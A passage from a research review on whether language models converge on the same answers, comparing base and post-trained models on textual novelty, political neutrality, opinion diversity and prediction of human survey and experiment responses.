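If the favourites come from pretraining, models trained on similar text should share many of them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the source of the metaphors for time described earlier, found that chat models from different companies give similar answers. The study covers more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and uses the same 100 requests as Fortier and colleagues' first experiment.

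The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of phone cases both included the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

As with the Tulu models, a similarity of 0.71 is no higher than expected from answers with different ideas. Counting the ideas directly gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors for time that 43 of Jiang's models wrote, and 90.2% of the answers included a river.

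That might reflect human usage, since people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers for comparison, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes them and reports that models' answers were more alike than people's in every language tested. Different models' answers had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.857 for repeated answers from the same model. Human usage therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the sameness, but this comparison can't show which stage of training explains the rest.

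Jiang has publicly blamed alignment, but the paper leaves the cause open, mentioning shared data pipelines and contamination from synthetic data (text written by other models). *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping web collections such as Common Crawl, similar architectures and overlapping fine-tuning methods as possible causes. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), which covers three years of models, acknowledges that its statistical method can't account for shared training data, common techniques or distillation (training one model on another's output).

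Fortier and colleagues' results for base models provide some evidence that shared pretraining text contributes to convergence. With the assistant-style opening, the models from Meta, the Allen Institute and Alibaba all favoured a shadow as the metaphor for doubt and a bridge for language. For time, Meta's Llama 3.1 favoured a river, while the other two favoured a thief.

That disagreement seems to disappear after post-training. Fortier and colleagues print one metaphor for time from each stage of the four Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 models, and all twelve compare time to a river. This is expected for Tulu 3, which starts from a Llama base model, but the Olmo 3 7B base model had compared time to a thief in 85% of cases. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled answers from 43 models, and only 4.5% of those answers included a thief.

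Synthetic data could explain this change, because models from other companies wrote many of the SFT examples for Olmo 3. If those models used the river metaphor more often, Olmo 3 could have learned to do the same. Shared pretraining text would then explain only why both metaphors were available, while the shared synthetic data would explain why rivers became more common. Twelve printed answers are too few to establish this, and the prompts for the base and post-trained models also differed.

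### How far base models depart from their source text

A base model could favour certain outputs and still write text that nobody has written before. Researchers test whether a model's text is new by searching large text collections for the word sequences it produces.

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) applied this method to early base models. In one test, only 2% to 3% of the models' two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in human text. But most of their sequences of five or more words were new, and sequences longer than six words were new more often than in human text.

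In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) found the opposite pattern in Pythia, a later family of base models. Compared with human writing, Pythia's output contained fewer new sequences of more than four words but more new shorter ones. Larger models and more restrictive sampling both reduced novelty, which may explain part of the disagreement.

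Exact matching misses text that repeats an idea in other words, so Lu, Sclar and colleagues (*AI as Humanity's Salieri*, 2024) also searched for close paraphrases. Their Creativity Index measures how little of a text someone could piece together from existing web text.

Suppose a ten-word sentence contains a seven-word phrase that also appears on a web page. If a match must be at least five words long, only the other three words count as new, and the score is 0.3. If a match must be at least eight words long, the phrase is too short to match, and the score is 1. The index adds the scores for a range of minimum lengths, so a higher total means more original phrasing. Lu and colleagues searched for matches in RedPajama, which contained 900 million web documents.

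In novel writing, RLHF reduced the index by an average of 30.1% when only exact matches counted, but by only 8.9% when paraphrases counted too. Lu and colleagues also compared passages from published books with the output of several models, most of them post-trained. The human passages scored 52.2% higher when only exact matches counted and 102.5% higher when paraphrases counted too. The table combines these results by setting the post-trained models' score to 100.

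| Matches counted | Post-trained models | Base models | Published authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact only | 100 | 143 | 152 |
| Exact and paraphrased | 100 | 110 | 203 |

Combining the two comparisons gives only a rough picture, because they used different sets of models. It suggests that base models' exact wording is nearly as original as published authors' wording, but that much of this originality disappears when paraphrases of existing text also count as unoriginal. By this measure, most of what RLHF removed was new wording for things that people had already written in similar terms. But the published authors were professionals, so the table doesn't show that base models are less original than ordinary writers.

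Text from the models also drew on fewer sources. Lu and colleagues needed an average of 13 web documents to match half the words in a machine-written text, compared with 41 for a human-written one. This comparison again used mostly post-trained models.

GPT-4 had learned from newer text than RedPajama contained, so Lu and colleagues searched for its phrasing in text written by chat versions of Gemma, Llama 3 and Mixtral. Human novel writing scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4's, which means GPT-4 shared more phrasing with the other models than people did. Lu and colleagues attribute this to similar pretraining data, but similar post-training could have the same effect, since all the models compared were post-trained.

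Overlap with web text also doesn't show agreement with the majority, because the web contains many unpopular opinions. A model that repeated one of them in familiar phrases would get a low Creativity Index, and a model that expressed a conventional opinion in unusual words would get a high one.

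## Whether varied answers include minority views

Most of the evidence so far concerns jokes, poems, stories, metaphors and random numbers, but one of the critics' oldest complaints is that models' prose avoids taking positions on disputed claims. A model could name fifty different cities and still never defend an unpopular opinion. The finished Olmo 3 models lost most of their base model's variety on contested questions, but the measures could not show which positions had disappeared.

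A model might do any of three things with an opinion few people hold, and being able to do one doesn't imply being able to do the others.

- **Reproduce it in proportion.** If 10% of people hold the opinion, about 10% of the model's answers express it.
- **State it when asked.** The model can give the case for the opinion, or estimate how many people hold it.
- **Reach a view that the corpus lacks.** The model arrives at a well-supported claim that nobody made in its source text.

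### Taking sides on political questions

Researchers have begun to test whether base models take sides more than their chat versions do. For *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed the position in each post, using five wordings of the question. Models could also answer "neutral" or "not sure". The table shows how often three pairs of models chose "neutral".

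| Model pair | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Post-training made all three models more neutral, which fits the complaint, though "neutral" was still a minority of their answers. The base models' low figures aren't evidence of firm convictions, because their answers to the five wordings agreed only 57% to 61% of the time. With "neutral" and "not sure" left out, the post-trained models were slightly more consistent than the base models about which side they took. The researchers used a temperature of zero, so these results can't show how much a model's position varies between samples.

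Base and chat models differ more sharply when they write freely. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences, most of them on politics, history or science. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and described access to abortion as "a right, not a privilege". The chat model called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and began listing arguments for and against. Tam reports that the chat model wrote balanced text on every prompt.

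When Osman and colleagues tested the same pair of Llama models, the chat model chose "neutral" only 11.4% of the time. How often it avoids taking a side therefore seems to depend heavily on the format. Tam makes a similar point about earlier studies that found a left-wing lean in chat models. Those studies mostly used questionnaires that force a choice between agreeing and disagreeing, so the models could not answer that there are arguments on both sides.

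Tam's examples support the reply to the critics on commitment, but much less on originality. The base model took sides, but it did so by writing what partisans commonly write. "A right, not a privilege" is a stock political phrase, and the model repeated its line about Medicare almost word for word. Tam also prints only one continuation per prompt, so readers can't tell whether the base model would argue the other side in another sample. The chat model hedged outside politics too, opening its advice on cooking steak by calling it "a matter of personal preference".

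A better test would rate how much each answer hedges. *Clash of Languages* (2026) has a suitable five-point scale. It defines hedging as adding opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats, and its top score is for answers whose position is hard to find. No published study is known to have used such a scale to compare free-form answers from a base model and its chat version.

### Chat models with fixed opinions

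Many chat models repeatedly take the same positions. *IssueBench* (2025) gave models neutrally worded writing requests on 212 issues, nearly all of which lack a consensus in society. Every model had a consistent default stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini mostly took one side on 111 of them.

*MillStone* (2025) asked chat models directly for their positions. On 24.3% of the issues, the models gave almost the same distribution of answers, usually with nearly every answer on one side. On 12 issues, at least two models differed by more than 80 percentage points. Claude Opus 4 was unusual in often refusing to take a position, especially on controversial political issues.

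So the complaint that chat models won't commit is too general. A critic could more plausibly object that each model commits to the same side every time, leaving people on the other side unrepresented. Neither study included base models, so the studies can't show whether post-training caused this.

### Where neutral answers come from

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced how models' positions change during post-training. They post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and saved copies as training progressed. From each copy, they collected five answers to each of 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

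The result depended on the examples used in SFT. Training the 3B Llama model on WildChat, whose answers came from an OpenAI chat model, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Both results match the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

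This is good evidence that a model can learn neutrality from another chat model's answers, and that neutrality is not an unavoidable effect of instruction training. It also shows how one developer's decision about tone can spread to other developers' models.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training changes positions very little, but their figures show somewhat more change than that. On climate change, preference training cut the share of neutral answers by between 10 and 24 percentage points, depending on the method. One would expect an increase if the preference data rewarded neutrality. GPT-4 rated the answers in that dataset, so the result shows little about human raters.

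A model that is evasive about abortion after post-training can still be overconfident about facts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Confidence rose with tuning on every test, but accuracy did not rise consistently. On one common-sense test, a Llama model's average stated confidence rose from 46.8% to 91.1%.

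### Predicting what people do

A larger body of evidence concerns how well models predict human choices. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people decided whether strings such as "bunkpunk" and "seaplane" were English words. The model reads the transcript up to each response and is scored on the probability it gives to the participant's actual response.

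Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both are below 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect. But the gap between base and instruction-tuned models has grown with each generation of Qwen.

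| Generation | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models themselves kept improving, so the widening gap isn't a sign that pretraining has become worse at capturing human behaviour.

Loss of variety cannot fully explain the post-trained models' worse scores. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, a model that gives A a probability of 95% will score badly whenever someone chooses B, but its best guess will still be right 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues therefore checked how often each model's most likely response matched the participant's. If post-training had only made the models more deterministic, this accuracy would have stayed the same or risen. Instead it fell, so post-training must also have changed which responses the models gave the highest probability.

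This goes further than the diversity results, but it doesn't show that base models represent minority opinions better. Much of the data comes from tasks such as recognising words, and some of what the base models captured was human error. In the printed transcript, the participant rejected "seaplane" as a word. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with shortcuts, and that base models may pick these up but training for correct answers may overwrite them.

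They also found that training can make a model more human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller set of these experiments, predicted people's behavior on unseen tasks better than it had before fine-tuning, with an effect size of 0.28.

### Describing a population instead of answering for it

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It combines 20 datasets of human choices and opinions and tests how well models predict the way a group's answers would divide between the options. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than dividing the answers equally.

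| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |

Above 10 billion parameters, the post-trained models mostly did better, though some small ones did worse than an equal split between the answers. But the two kinds of model had different tasks. Hu and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the base models, but asked the post-trained models to write out percentages because those models did much better that way. As in the earlier test with US states, a chat model may be able to describe a spread of answers that it wouldn't produce itself.

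Instruction tuning also improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people disagree. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects: the model follows the task better, but its predictions lose spread. The loss of spread is the effect that matters for minority views, because there is hardly any minority to represent when nearly everyone agrees.

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) shows how large the difference between describing and answering can be. Doudkin, who works at the company Minds AI Labs, had chat models play up to 500 survey respondents, each with a stated age, gender, region and level of education or social grade. Respondents could tick several options, but 66 of 128 options received no ticks, counting each option once per model. In the German survey, 23%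 of real respondents named immigration as an important issue, but none of the simulated respondents from two of the three models did.

When Doudkin instead asked for the probability that each respondent would tick each option, none of the 128 came out at zero. That difference is partly automatic, because an option's result is above zero if even one respondent has a tiny probability of ticking it. The average error is a fairer comparison. Simulated respondents who ticked boxes missed the real percentages by 12.4 points on average. Asking the same models what percentage of the population would choose each option, with no simulated respondents, reduced the error to 6.3 points.

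These models could state that a minority existed and roughly how large it was, but often could not reproduce it when answering as one respondent at a time. Doudkin tested no base models, so the results don't show whether post-training is the cause.

### Disagreement between people and noise within a person

A varied set of answers can also come from a population in which everyone thinks alike. For example, half the residents of one town might always say front doors should be red and half always say blue, while in another town every resident tosses a coin each time they are asked. A survey that asks each person once would find a roughly even split in both towns, but only the first contains two groups with different opinions.

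Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, separated these cases by asking each simulated person twice. They had models play 150 people and name the colour each person associated with each of 199 words. Their score compares how much a person's two answers differ with how much different people's answers differ. It was 15.82 for real people and lower for every model. Preference-trained models generally scored no higher than comparable models without that training.

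In another experiment, people and models judged which of two animals, or two politicians, was more similar to a third. From the answers, the researchers estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. The estimate for real people was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. The models mostly showed no such increase from animals to politicians. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may target political subjects more during alignment, which would fit the neutral answers in Tam's tests.

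This study provides little evidence about base models, though supporters of the reply sometimes cite it. It mainly compares instruction-tuned models with preference-trained ones, all with 7 billion parameters. The one base model in the set gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of both main results.

The study found that putting unrelated or scrambled Wikipedia sentences before the question raised diversity scores more than describing a person did, which is a reason to distrust easy ways of adding variety. Similarly, Binz and colleagues found that adding facts about a real participant, such as age, nationality and education, to the prompt barely improved predictions of that person's behavior, for both base and post-trained models.

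### Training models to match opinion surveys

Santurkar and colleagues compared models with American survey respondents in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), the standard early study of models' opinions. Jo (2026) reports in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that the fine-tuned models in that study leaned to the left. Murthy and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that models asked to answer as members of a particular group still didn't match that group's answers.

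Jo used its questions to test whether training can fix the mismatch. A 1B Llama chat model began with an average distance of 0.22 from the human answers, on a measure that also counts how far apart the options are. Changing the temperature for all questions reduced this to 0.17, and fine-tuning on the human answers reduced it to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. So part of the original error came from the model putting too much probability on its top answers, which temperature can correct. Temperature can't change the order in which the model ranks the answers, so a model that ranks a minority view above the majority one needs retraining.

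Using more data in the survey experiment described earlier, Skobelev and colleagues brought the collision ratios of four small chat models close to 1. They also measured how much probability would have to move between options for a model's answers to match the human ones. The median fell from 32–76%, depending on the model and survey, to 6–11%, so minority answers received roughly their proper share. The collision ratios alone wouldn't show that the right answers had become more common.

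This took a few thousand survey answers, and fine-tuning on fewer could move a model away from the human level. One Qwen model started near the human level on the General Social Survey, with a ratio of 0.99. Early fine-tuning raised the ratio to 2.22, and more data then brought it back down.

Skobelev and colleagues also explain why a model can start out too varied, as two of the four did on programming problems. If p is the human distribution over answers, C(p) its collision probability, b the model's average error on each answer, and V the variance between training runs, the expected ratio is

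E[R] = 1 + (V + ‖b‖² + 2p·b) / C(p).

V and ‖b‖² can only raise the ratio, while 2p·b can raise or lower it. In the town from the earlier example, 90% prefer red and 10% prefer blue. We ignore V here. A model that splits its answers evenly has errors of −0.4 and +0.4, so ‖b‖² is 0.32 and 2p·b is −0.64. The ratio is 0.61, and the model is too varied. A model that says red 99% of the time has errors of +0.09 and −0.09, so both terms are positive and the ratio is 1.20.

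### How much low loss guarantees

The earlier result that a model's variety approaches its source's as the match improves follows from a limit that Skobelev and colleagues prove:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

Here q is the model's distribution, and KL(p‖q) is its excess loss in nats (units based on natural logarithms), meaning its average loss minus the lowest possible. A collision is an event on pairs of answers, so its probability under p and under q can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between them. Because pairs of independent answers have twice the divergence of single answers, the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of KL(p‖q).

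At first sight, this answers the critics of next-token prediction, because pretraining reduces loss.

The guarantee is somewhat informative for a survey question with a handful of options. After full fine-tuning, the median excess loss on the survey answers was between 0.012 and 0.045 nats. The difference in collision probability can therefore be at most 0.11 at the low end of that range and 0.21 at the high end. Skobelev and colleagues measured much smaller differences, of 0.02 to 0.03.

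The bound soon becomes uninformative for longer text, because the excess loss adds up over the whole answer. A model with only 0.01 nats of excess loss per token reaches 3 nats over a 300-token answer. The square root of 3 is about 1.73, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. At that rate, it stops being informative at 100 tokens. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge this limit in an appendix. A base model might still write essays as varied as its source text, but this theorem can't show that it does.

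Views held by small minorities can also nearly disappear from a model's output with little effect on the loss. Suppose 1% of people hold a view and the model expresses it only 0.1% of the time. The excess loss is about 0.014 nats, and the collision probability is off by 0.018. Both errors are about as small as those in the best survey results after fine-tuning. Loss and collision probability mostly reflect common answers, so checking whether a model represents a rare opinion requires measuring that opinion separately.

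### Stating a view and discovering one

Models clearly have the second of the three abilities, at least for views common enough to appear in the source text. The Llama base model continued sentences about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the American Civil Liberties Union in each organisation's own voice. The chat model described both from the outside, but it stated positions that many readers reject when it set out arguments for and against abortion access. This counts against the claim that language models can express only the majority view, but it doesn't show that a model will choose an unpopular position without being led to it.

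Surveys and psychology experiments can't test whether a model can reach a well-supported view that its corpus lacks, because they score the model against answers that people have already given. A model with a better answer than any respondent's would lose points. Some of the loss of human-likeness that Binz and colleagues found may therefore be an improvement. If most participants get a reasoning problem wrong and a post-trained model gets it right, post-training would have moved the model away from the consensus, contrary to what both the critics and the usual reply to them would suggest. But the right answer to a familiar problem is probably somewhere in the training text, so it would not be a new view.

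Training a model to match a population might even make new views less likely. Jo also fine-tuned the small Llama model on answers from the game show Family Feud, where contestants guess the most popular replies to a question. The model's answers moved closer to the public's, but it lost its creative ability on other tasks.

A proper test needs claims that someone can check without counting how many people believe them. Mathematics supplies many, because a proof is valid or invalid whatever the majority thinks. There are few in political and moral disputes, where people would have no agreed way to tell whether a model's new position on abortion, for example, was an insight or a mistake.
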